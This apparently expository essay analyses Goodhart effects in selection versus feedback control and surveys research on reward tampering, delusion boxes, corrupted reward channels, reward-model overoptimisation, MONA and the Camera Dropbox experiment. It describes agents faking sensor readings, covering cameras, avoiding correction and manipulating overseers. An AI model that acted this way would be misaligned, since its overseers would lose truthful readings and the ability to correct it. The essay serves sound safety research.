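Score A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Score B overrates a, the most common output and the worst one.

One method is best-of-n, with up to 4,096 candidates. The second, flexible reweighting, stands in for training and multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score. The third, bounded conditioning, stands in for editing a prompt. It can shift probability only by a limited amount along one fixed direction, towards e or towards a. Wahi warns that these methods are simplified substitutes and don't show how often real language models exploit faulty scores.

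The next table gives the average true reward, which starts at 0.31. "Furthest setting" means the strongest optimisation Wahi considered. The "equal scores" columns, calculated from Wahi's inputs, compare the methods when each has an average score of about 0.79 on A or 0.87 on B.

| Method | Score A: furthest setting | Score A: equal scores | Score B: furthest setting | Score B: equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
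| Flexible reweighting | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Bounded conditioning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At the furthest settings on score A, bounded conditioning looks safest because its limits keep it from concentrating on output e. On score B, it does worse than flexible reweighting because its limits don't keep it away from a common output. So the methods' ranking depends on where the score is faulty.

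The ranking also depends on how we match the pressure. At equal scores, bounded conditioning has the lowest true reward on both A and B. It did well at the furthest setting on A because it stopped earlier. When the three methods are matched on score A, their KL divergences from the starting distribution are also nearly equal, at about 1.2, but their true rewards range from 0.60 to 0.68. The fault can therefore do different amounts of harm even when both the score and the divergence are matched.

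### Does Goodhart's law apply to controllers?

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four types:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing high values of the proxy also chooses high values of the noise.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. For example, wind gauges may read too low at speeds beyond those they were built for.
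- Causal: the optimiser's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Someone who builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: other people with different goals exploit the proxy. In the perhaps legendary story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the reward.

According to the paper, selection pressure alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, while causal effects require an intervention. Manheim later applied this to Demski's distinction between selection and control, leaving out adversarial effects for simplicity. A pure controller can't try out a state without entering it, and may not be able to return. Manheim therefore argued that causal failures matter more in control, while regressional and extremal failures are worse in selection.

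In Manheim's rocket example, a computer search for a flight path might choose a slingshot around the sun that would kill the crew, because it scored paths only on fuel use. Causal failures can also happen during selection, for example if debris from many test launches endangers later tests, but Manheim thought they were more common in control. They can also occur under little optimization pressure. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* gives the example of someone filling a cup to the top. Overfilling the cup is an extremal failure, while breaking it against a wall when moving it to catch more water is a causal one.

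Demski replied that it might make most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in the causal case. A selection process has an explicit score, which an observer can compare with what people wanted. Demski argued that observers infer a controller's goal from the outcome it steers the world towards, so there is no separate proxy to compare with the goal. A controller with an explicit objective would probably be running a search internally, and the law would apply to that search. Demski made an exception for reinforcement learning, where a system can interfere with its own reward signal.

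Manheim agreed that the law works differently in the two cases but still thought the connections were worth studying, particularly for causal failures. Demski then partly retreated, saying the categories might apply to controllers after all, but in a more complicated way. Demski had called the original objection vague and only weakly endorsed.

The thermostat is a clear answer to Demski's objection. Its reading is the proxy, the room's temperature is the goal, and anyone with a better thermometer can measure the difference. The goal comes from the occupants, but an employer's goal also comes from outside the test score. Observers can use Powers's test for the controlled variable to find out what a controller is holding steady, even in an animal.

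Manheim's view of regressional effects is right about how they grow, but not always about how large they are. In a feedback loop, random sensor errors still average to zero, and a higher gain doesn't widen the gap between the reading and the true temperature. But when the building's rooms average 20°C, tight control leaves twice as much error variance as selecting a room that reads 20°C.

Extremal effects can be severe in control if the reference is outside the sensor's working range. Suppose an engineer sets a wind tunnel to 30 metres per second, but the gauge never reads above 28. A controller with integral action will keep speeding up the fan until it reaches its limit. Skogestad's reactor fails in a similar way when no setting can produce the required concentration. With an ordinary reference and a working sensor, though, nothing drives the loop to extremes, which supports Manheim's ranking.

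The causal case fits Manheim's view best. When the sensor's error depends on the controller's actions, as with the thermostat above the vent, the reading gap grows with control effort. A single pass over a fixed pool has no equivalent effect. Drift is also an important cause of growing gaps, but it doesn't fit any of the four types well, because the sensor gets worse whether or not anyone acts on its readings.

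### Optimisation that changes the state

Neth's philosophical treatment of proxies, *Against Proxy Optimization*, is closer to control than the statistics of selection are. Neth notes that in Leonard Savage's decision theory, people are uncertain about the state of the world but can't change it. Neth instead studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which optimisation changes the state, which is a list of features such as happiness and beauty. Producing more of any feature uses up limited resources, and the proxy covers only some of the features.

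In this model, if the process reaches the highest possible proxy value, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the process could reduce it and use the resources for something the proxy counts. Competition for the same resources may also explain why two features that normally occur together can stop doing so when the process optimizes the proxy.

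In Neth's example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each.

Whether maximising the proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature left out of the proxy starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The condition does not determine how soon this happens, and the proxy may be useful for a while.

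The harm in this mechanism comes from what the proxy leaves out, so it can occur even when happiness is measured perfectly. The mechanism does require a process that keeps pushing the proxy upwards. A controller that held happiness at 3 would leave enough resources for 3.58 of beauty, for a total of 6.58, close to the maximum. But the controller wouldn't produce or protect that beauty, because beauty would be outside its loop, like the side effects in Powers's theory.

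Neth considers stopping when the true value starts to fall, but notes that the fall can be hard to detect because some features are difficult to measure and some effects take time to appear. A fixed reference makes detecting the fall unnecessary, but someone has to choose a safe value in advance. Influences outside the process may also keep it from reaching the harmful extreme, though Neth thinks relying on them would be unwise.

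## When a controller gains by acting on its sensor

Holding happiness at a safe reference works in Neth's example because the controller can raise its happiness reading only by producing happiness. Many controllers can also change a reading by affecting the sensor. This may be a side effect of normal operation, as with the thermostat above the heating vent. It may also be the easiest way to bring the reading to the reference, as it was for the worker who held the thermometer under the cold tap.

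### Leaks from the action to the sensor

The thermostat above the vent can register a 10-degree rise when the room has warmed by only 8 degrees, because hot air from the vent adds the other 2 at the sensor. Nobody chose this gap, and the controller follows the same rule as one with an accurate sensor.

More generally, suppose each unit of action moves the state by 1 and the sensor by a further a. A controller with integral action that has to correct its reading by c then settles at

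change in the true state = c / (1 + a)

reading gap = ac / (1 + a).

The gap is a fixed fraction of the correction, one-fifth when a is 0.25. The thermostat is therefore least accurate on the coldest nights, and an owner who checks it in summer, with the heating off, will find no error.

Leaks in the opposite direction do more harm. Suppose the furnace's fan draws cold air from a hallway over the sensor, so that the value of a is negative. At a = −0.25, the room has to warm by 13.3 degrees to raise the reading by 10. At a = −0.5, it has to warm by 20 degrees, so a room that was 10 degrees too cold ends up 10 degrees too hot. At a = −1, the reading doesn't respond to the heating at all, and integral action drives the furnace to its limit. A positive leak can't overheat the room, because it makes the controller stop early, with the room closer to the target than at the start.

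### Choosing between the world and the sensor

Now suppose the controller has two separate actions. It can warm the room by u degrees, which raises the reading equally, or it can run a small heater beside the sensor, which raises only the reading, by v degrees. The penalties are u² and 4v², so raising the reading by a given amount carries four times the penalty if the controller heats the sensor instead of the room. The controller has to correct the reading by c with the smallest total penalty.

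Since u + v = c, the total cost is (c − v)² + 4v². Its derivative with respect to v is −2(c − v) + 8v, which is zero at v = c/5. The sensor therefore supplies a fifth of the correction, even though moving it by a given amount costs four times as much as heating the room by that amount. Because the costs are squared, the first small movement of the sensor adds almost nothing to the total, while the last degree of room heating adds more than any earlier degree. For a correction of 10 degrees, heating the room alone costs 100, and the cheapest split costs 64 + 16 = 80.

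If penalties grow with the square of the change, and moving the sensor is penalized b times as heavily as moving the room, the sensor's share is 1/(1 + b). At b = 99 the share is 1%, and no finite b makes it zero. With linear penalties, such as 1 per degree of room heating and 4 per degree at the sensor, the controller would leave the sensor alone as long as the furnace could make the whole change by itself.

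Often the furnace can't. The table shows what happens under squared costs when the equipment can warm the room by at most 6 degrees.

| Correction needed | No limit: room warmed by | No limit: reading gap | Limit of 6: room warmed by | Limit of 6: reading gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

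Once the necessary correction exceeds 7.5 degrees, the controller has to make up the rest by moving the sensor, and the reading gap grows by one degree for each further degree of correction. Raising the penalty for moving the sensor no longer reduces the gap, unless the controller can stop short of the reference.

Once the heater reaches its limit, acting on the sensor doesn't increase the goal shortfall. If the room needs 10 degrees of heating and the heater can supply only 6, the room ends up 4 degrees too cold whether or not the controller has access to its sensor. But acting on the sensor makes the display show 20°C instead of 16°C, so nobody knows that the room needs another heater.

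With no limit on the furnace, the two-action controller ends up with the same numbers as the thermostat above the vent. This also holds for a controller that tolerates some error: one that minimises (r − y)² + u² + 4v² warms the room by 4.4 degrees and leaves a gap of 1.1, as the vent thermostat did at a gain of 1. An inspector therefore can't tell from the size of the gap whether an optimiser chose it. Capping the heating at 6 degrees would reveal the difference. The vent thermostat's reading would then rise by only 7.5, and its display would show that the room is too cold, while the two-action controller's gap would double and its display would look normal.

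### What an incentive requires

A controller has a working incentive to act on its sensor if three conditions hold:

- A causal path runs from its actions to the sensor.
- Some process can find that path, whether this is the controller's own planning, its training or a designer's search.
- For at least part of the correction, using the path costs less than changing the world.

The worker at the nitroglycerin factory met all three conditions, as do people who tamper with pollution monitors. The thermostat above the vent has the path, but it can't search. It supplies heat according to the difference between the reference and the reading, and would do the same if the vent were on the other side of the room.

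One-shot selection searches only the candidates in its pool, but it can still pick one that already fools the sensor. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this with an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state, and each state has a function that converts the reward the agent would have received into the reward it observes. If one action leaves the sensor stuck at 1, the agent observes a reward of 1 whatever the original reward was, and a filter that tries this action will choose it.

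A filter can't build such a trick step by step, though. Suppose fooling the sensor takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options for each. A random sequence succeeds about once in a million tries, so best-of-100 has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a sequence that works. A system that learns over many attempts can work backwards. Once it has found that the tenth move produces a high reading, it can learn to reach the position that allows that move, and then the position before that. Best-of-n no longer protects against such tricks if its candidates come from a system that already plans this way.

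### The delusion box

As moving the sensor takes less effort, the sensor's share of the correction rises towards 100%. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examine the extreme case, in which changing the reading takes no effort. They place a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action on the environment and a program for the box, which can replace the environment's output with anything the agent chooses. At first the box passes the output through unchanged.

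Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds:

- A reward-seeking agent sets the box to produce the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent uses the box to produce observations that indicate success, if this is quicker than succeeding.
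- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores points for predicting its next observation, sets the box to produce a predictable sequence.
- A knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations that rule out many possible environments. The box can return only what the agent programmed, so the best such agent doesn't use it consistently.

The argument for the reward-seeking agent is a short calculation. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and m the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pm + (1 − p), since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

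p > 1 / (2 − m).

The agent has to be at least two-thirds sure that the box exists if ordinary behaviour earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if ordinary behaviour earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observations takes five, it only has to be about 3% sure.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. They also make extreme assumptions about the box: it takes no effort to use, never fails and leaves the agent in no danger. They relax the assumption of no danger by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It already receives the maximum reward for as long as its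 code survives, so it only has to control threats to that code. A controller that has taken control of its own sensor reading may therefore still act a great deal on the world.

### Corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses one model for sensor faults, software bugs and deliberate tampering. A system moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that converts this into the observed reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the system collects than the best policy for that environment would.

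"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem: if any true rewards and any corruption functions are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The policy therefore behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

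Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one environment the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth 0, and in another the values are reversed. A robot that spends a fraction f of its time in the shower has an average regret of 1 − f in the first environment and f in the second. Whatever f is, at least one of these regrets is a half or more.

This is unsurprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between reading and truth. The next theorem is more worrying, because it applies even when only a few states are corrupt, the system can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. It covers two idealised systems, one that maximises the observed reward and one that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. In the worst case, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of states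 that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states the regret is 0.99. The system that tries to maximise true reward fails because it can't check which states are corrupt. It settles on the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, and in the worst-case environment that state is corrupt.

One remedy is to give the system other sources of information about a state's reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns that reward only by visiting the state, so it has nothing to check an inflated reading against. If it could also ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, it could compare the answers. Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With q = 2, observations from five states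 are enough because at least three are correct and form a majority. This majority is no longer guaranteed if the controller can corrupt all of its sources at once, since the number of corrupt states may then exceed q.

The other remedy, quantilisation, is to choose at random among the high scorers instead of taking the top one. Suppose a fraction c of all states is corrupt and the system picks at random from states with an observed reward of at least δ. Under the assumption that high rewards are common, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most c/(1 − δ), so the expected true reward is at least

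δ(1 − c/(1 − δ)).

The limit on regret is lowest at δ = 1 − √c, where regret is at most 1 − (1 − √c)². That is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt (c = 0.001) and 0.19 if 1% are. Choosing actions at random doesn't give the same protection, because most of the available actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

Quantilisation resembles the randomised version of best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues studied, and it also requires someone to choose how hard to select. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a version that draws actions from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. If the average error under that distribution is 0.01, choosing from the top 10% overestimates the value by at most 0.1 on average, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 1. They point out that it is unclear where the trusted distribution would come from, and that selecting harder may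 seem to improve performance until a sudden failure.

The guarantee is also weak against a controller that can freely tamper with its sensor. If a robot can tape over its camera anywhere, each arrangement of the house corresponds to two states, one with the camera working and one with it taped over. Half of the states are then corrupt, and the regret can be as high as 0.91.

### Finding the path in a diagram

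Designers can check for a path from action to sensor before building anything. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show cause and effect between a system's decision, the quantities it might affect and the utility it maximises. To define an instrumental control incentive on a quantity X, they suppose that the system could choose its influence on X separately from its other effects. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, that choice would change the expected utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

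For the thermostat above the vent, the heating affects the reading, and therefore the score, along two paths, one through the room's temperature and one through the sensor error. Moving the thermostat to another wall removes the arrow from heating to sensor error, and with it the possible incentive.

A designer can also remove a path by changing what the system maximises. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks, and it can make a user's clicks easier to predict by showing posts that change the user's opinions. If the designer instead rewards it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, the recommender gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. This works only if the model doesn't include the effects of earlier posts on the user.

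*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) redraws the delusion box as a path from the action to the relationship between world and sensor, then to the observation and the reward. In the paper's example, a simulated robot gets rewards for diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also stick small pictures of diamonds to its camera, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them before going to the goal area.

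A path shows only that an incentive is possible, so designers can use diagrams to rule incentives out but not to prove they exist. Diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. The two-action controller has the same diagram whether moving the sensor carries 4 times or 99 times the penalty of moving the room, but moving the sensor supplies 20% of the correction in the first case and 1% in the second.

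How much a controller loses by acting on its sensor depends partly on what else the sensor is used for. The researchers note that if the robot steers by the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens also deprives it of information it needs. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the robot can cover that camera without losing this information.

An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the reasons an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on whether influencing the variable would help or hurt optimal policies. The paper proves that the two have the same graphical criteria, so a diagram isn't enough to tell them apart.

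### How far ahead the controller looks

Some tampering needs preparation. Suppose the small heater beside the sensor must first be installed, at a cost of 20. If the room needs 5 degrees of correction every day, heating the room alone costs 25 a day. The lowest-cost split between heating the room and heating the sensor costs 20, so the small heater saves 5 a day. A controller that minimises each day's cost separately never installs it, but one that plans more than four days ahead does.

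In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on the reward for that step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the system can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see why they are useful.

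They prove that a system trained with MONA has a control incentive over the current step's state and rewards but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary system has a control incentive over all of them. The proof uses the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. In the ordinary diagram, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward, which counts towards the utility. In the MONA diagram, only the current step's rewards count, so no path runs from the action through a later state to the utility. A MONA system therefore gains nothing by blocking a camera now to collect more reward later, as in the Camera Dropbox experiment.

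The theorem doesn't cover tampering that brings an immediate gain. Once the small heater is installed, using it lowers the cost on the same day, so even a one-step controller will switch it on. With a correction of 12 degrees, the heater lowers the daily cost by 28.8, which is more than the installation cost of 20, so a one-step controller would also install it. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the system still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer whose approval it receives.

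The overseer's judgement also has to be a prediction. If the overseer lets the task run to the end and uses the final score as the approval, the current reward includes later ones and the incentive returns.

The theorem is about incentives, and a system may still do things it has no incentive to do. It could block a camera by accident or because of a habit it acquired before this training. A longer horizon also doesn't always lead to a higher total reward. In one small example, a system that looks one step ahead collects 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91, because the route that is better in the short term also happens to be better in the long term.

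Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval used in MONA equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current action, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert's own. But MONA sacrifices some performance, because a system trained this way is unlikely to learn an excellent strategy whose merit no overseer can recognise in advance.

### Would a controller that valued the world want a false reading?

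People who want a warm house gain nothing from a thermometer that reads too high, so one could object that tampering is a problem only for badly specified controllers, and that one designed to value the room's temperature would leave its sensor alone. The cost model supports this objection. If the controller must warm the room by c, rather than raise the reading by c, running the heater beside the sensor uses energy and achieves nothing.

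A system that aims to get a high output from a box that issues rewards has a reason to hack the box. In a design that Demski and Garrabrant credit to Daniel Dewey, the system instead runs the expected outcomes of its plans through the box as it is now, which gives the plan to hack it a low score.

A plan's expected outcome could be either a future state of the world or a future sensor reading. If the controller scores plans by their expected readings, a plan to fake those readings still scores well. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its input. In a thermostat, turning down the dial is an example of the first, and warming the sensor is an example of the second. Scoring plans by the current reward function can protect that function from tampering, but it doesn't protect the sensor.

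This protection can also make the system hard to correct. In a version of the diamond example, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the robot visits a user, who corrects the function. A robot that accounts for how a changed reward function would alter its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A robot that plans as if its current function would always guide it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

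To protect the sensor from tampering, the system has to score its estimate of the world instead of the sensor's reading. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that the system first learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to judging that his dogs are happy in the kitchen when he can't see or hear them. Watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing his estimate of how the dogs are.

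Designers can't write such a utility function directly in terms of the model, because the system hasn't learned the model yet. They have to supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the system has to find the matching parts of its model. If nothing matches, the design fails. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, which he says are not a proof for a broad class of agents.

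The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is true of a generally bad model, but a model can also be good at everything except recognising its own sensor's faults.

Suppose the two-action controller must now bring its estimate of the room's temperature to the target, and its model wrongly counts a fraction k of any warming at the sensor as warming of the room. For a correction of 10 degrees, the room ends up 2 degrees too cold when k is 1, about 0.6 when k is 0.5, and only 0.02 when k is 0.1. A modest error in the model therefore does little harm while the furnace has spare capacity. If the furnace can supply only 6 degrees, a controller with k = 0.5 has to warm the sensor by 8 degrees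 to bring its estimate to the target, twice as much as a controller with k = 1, which relies entirely on the reading. When k is 0, warming the sensor does not raise the estimate, so the estimate correctly shows that the room is too cold.

Everitt and colleagues add further conditions for rewards based on a system's beliefs. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is difficult if they are the internal state of a neural network. The system's observations must also sometimes show whether the task is going well, because its beliefs can't contain information it never received.

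Even a perfect model of the sensor doesn't determine what the system should value. If the system aims to satisfy people's preferences, it can also influence those preferences. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. A system with an accurate model of what everyone wants could still satisfy preferences most easily by handing out the drug and then supplying more of it.

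## Experiments with learning systems

An incentive to exploit a faulty reading has no effect unless some process discovers how to exploit it. Reinforcement learning is one such process. It is a feedback loop, but like the tomato breeder's, it has no reference, so it adjusts toward a higher score in every round until somebody stops it.

Experimenters can find out what this pressure does to the goal if they have a second measure of success that the training never uses.

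### One proxy, two optimisers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised the same proxy by best-of-n, which keeps whichever of n answers from a language model the proxy scores highest, and by reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to raise the proxy's score. Human judgements would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model also compared pairs of the language model's answers. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to predict its preferences from 90,000 of these comparisons in the main experiments.

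With both methods, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the true reward for each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the methods and between proxies. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the curves.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
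|---|---|---|
| True reward gained at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The best-of-n formula, chosen using results from pools of up to 1,000 candidates, also predicted the true reward well in tests on pools of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the other formulas tested fitted worse.

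Gao and colleagues warn that equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization pressure. Training can increase divergence through changes that don't affect the score, and a very small change in the right place can transform a model's behaviour. So although both the rise and the fall in true reward take more divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning has a larger gap between proxy score and true reward early on and later reaches a higher peak of true reward.

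The divergence also grows at different rates under the two methods. Under best-of-n it grows roughly as ln n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. This difference affects how much true reward is lost by optimizing past the best point. Suppose best-of-n does best with 19 candidates, a divergence of 2. According to the fitted curve, tripling the number of candidates would lose only about 6% of the gain in true reward, and losing all of it would take about 8,100 candidates. If reinforcement learning does best after 1,000 steps, the gain would be gone after about 2,700 steps, and after 3,000 the system would be slightly worse than before training.

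Of the results in these experiments, this calculation comes closest to directly answering whether a loop separates the proxy from the goal faster than a filter does. Near the best setting, a small error does much less harm in a filter than in a training loop, because the filter's pressure grows so slowly with the number of candidates, n. But the calculation assumes that the fitted curves and the growth of the divergence are accurate, and candidates and training steps still have no common unit.

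### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in the true reward. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the true reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes they tried. The larger model started from a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation. The true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward, even though a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's faults sooner.

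They also tried the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true reward, so it affected the true reward much as stopping training earlier would. They caution that this result may depend on their training setup.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal effects, in which training moves the model towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after extra length has stopped improving the answers. The fall can't be explained by normally distributed proxy errors that are independent of a normally distributed true reward, because the true reward would then have kept rising with the proxy score, as it does for the employer who tests applicants.

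This explanation suggests a remedy similar to recalibrating a drifting thermometer, which is to collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new proxy. Suppose the training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy. If α and β stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, the true reward increases by

βd ln k.

When training uses a single proxy, the true reward peaks at βd, where d is the distance at the peak. Using four stages would multiply the reward at that distance by about 2.4, according to a formula that Gao and colleagues derived but did not test. They expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

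The experiment's biggest limitation is that it used a reward model as the true goal, so the results don't capture any difference between that model's preferences and what people really want. The language models came from the GPT-3 series, which is now very old. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate the proxy strategically, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

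*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a later analysis (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) of selection by a faulty score. The true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, as expected from the statistics of selection. Aouad and colleagues also cite attempts to replace the single proxy with an ensemble of reward models, which reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

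### Rising pressure in small worlds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used decision processes small enough for a computer to find the best possible behaviour, which no one can calculate for a language model. Some were square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, some were grids with a cliff that the system could slip over, and others were random networks or trees. For each one, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it.

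The researchers raised the pressure in two ways. In the first, they gradually reduced a bonus that the system received for acting unpredictably. In the second, the system chose actions with probabilities that rose exponentially with their value under the proxy, and the researchers made the exponential steeper. Both systems act almost at random at low pressure and follow the best policy for the proxy at full pressure. The researchers then looked for cases in which the true reward was lower at full pressure than at some lower pressure.

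They found such a drop in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The figure is a poor guide to how often training goes wrong in practice, because it depends on how they drew the rewards and how far the proxies were from the true rewards. The results show that a drop is far from inevitable and that it can occur without a learned reward model or a language model.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. A walker in a walled field can illustrate the idea. The walker wants to get as far north as possible but follows a score that rewards movement 30 degrees north of east. In the open field, each metre walked in that direction also gains half a metre to the north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The walker follows it south-east because this still raises the score, by about a quarter of a point per metre, but each of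 those metres now loses 0.7 metres of northward progress.

In a decision process, each policy corresponds to a point in such a field, given by how often it takes each action in each state. The environment's rules set the walls, and both rewards are directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, following the proxy almost always helps at first. Whether it later does harm depends on the walls. The limit on resources in Neth's example of happiness and beauty works the same way.

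Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. They also report that the drop was less severe for myopic systems, which give little weight to future rewards.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested that kind of short-sighted training on tasks where a system can interfere with its own evaluation. According to their theorem about control incentives, one-step training removes the incentive to set up false rewards for later. They ran the experiments to check whether this happens in practice.

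Camera Dropbox takes place on a grid, four cells by four in most experiments, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The designers want the system to push one box into the hole. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. A box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so a system that puts one there first can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

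The measured reward is 1 for each box in the hole. The true reward, which the system never receives, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. Each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A second box therefore adds as much measured reward as 100 steps subtract, so a system that maximises the total measured reward gains by blocking the camera whenever there is time.

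The researchers compared ordinary training, which counts all the rewards in an episode, with MONA, their one-step method. To imitate an overseer's approval, they calculated how valuable each position would be for a system that does the task as intended and added this value to the reward. They could then make the overseer less reliable by adding random noise.

With accurate approval, the one-step system pushed a single box into the hole and left the camera alone. Lengthening the horizon from one step towards the full 50 made the system more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon let it perform well without ever blocking the camera.

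Without any approval, the system needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, because most of the moves towards the hole earn no immediate reward. But it avoided blocking the camera better than it did with very noisy approval, probably because random errors in the approval reward some of the moves that lead to blocking.

The safe horizon also depended on how hard the trick was. In another version, the grid held four semi-transparent boxes, and hiding the hole took one, two or three of them. The more boxes it took, the further ahead the system could look without learning to hide the hole. Designers of real systems can't set the horizon this way, because they won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

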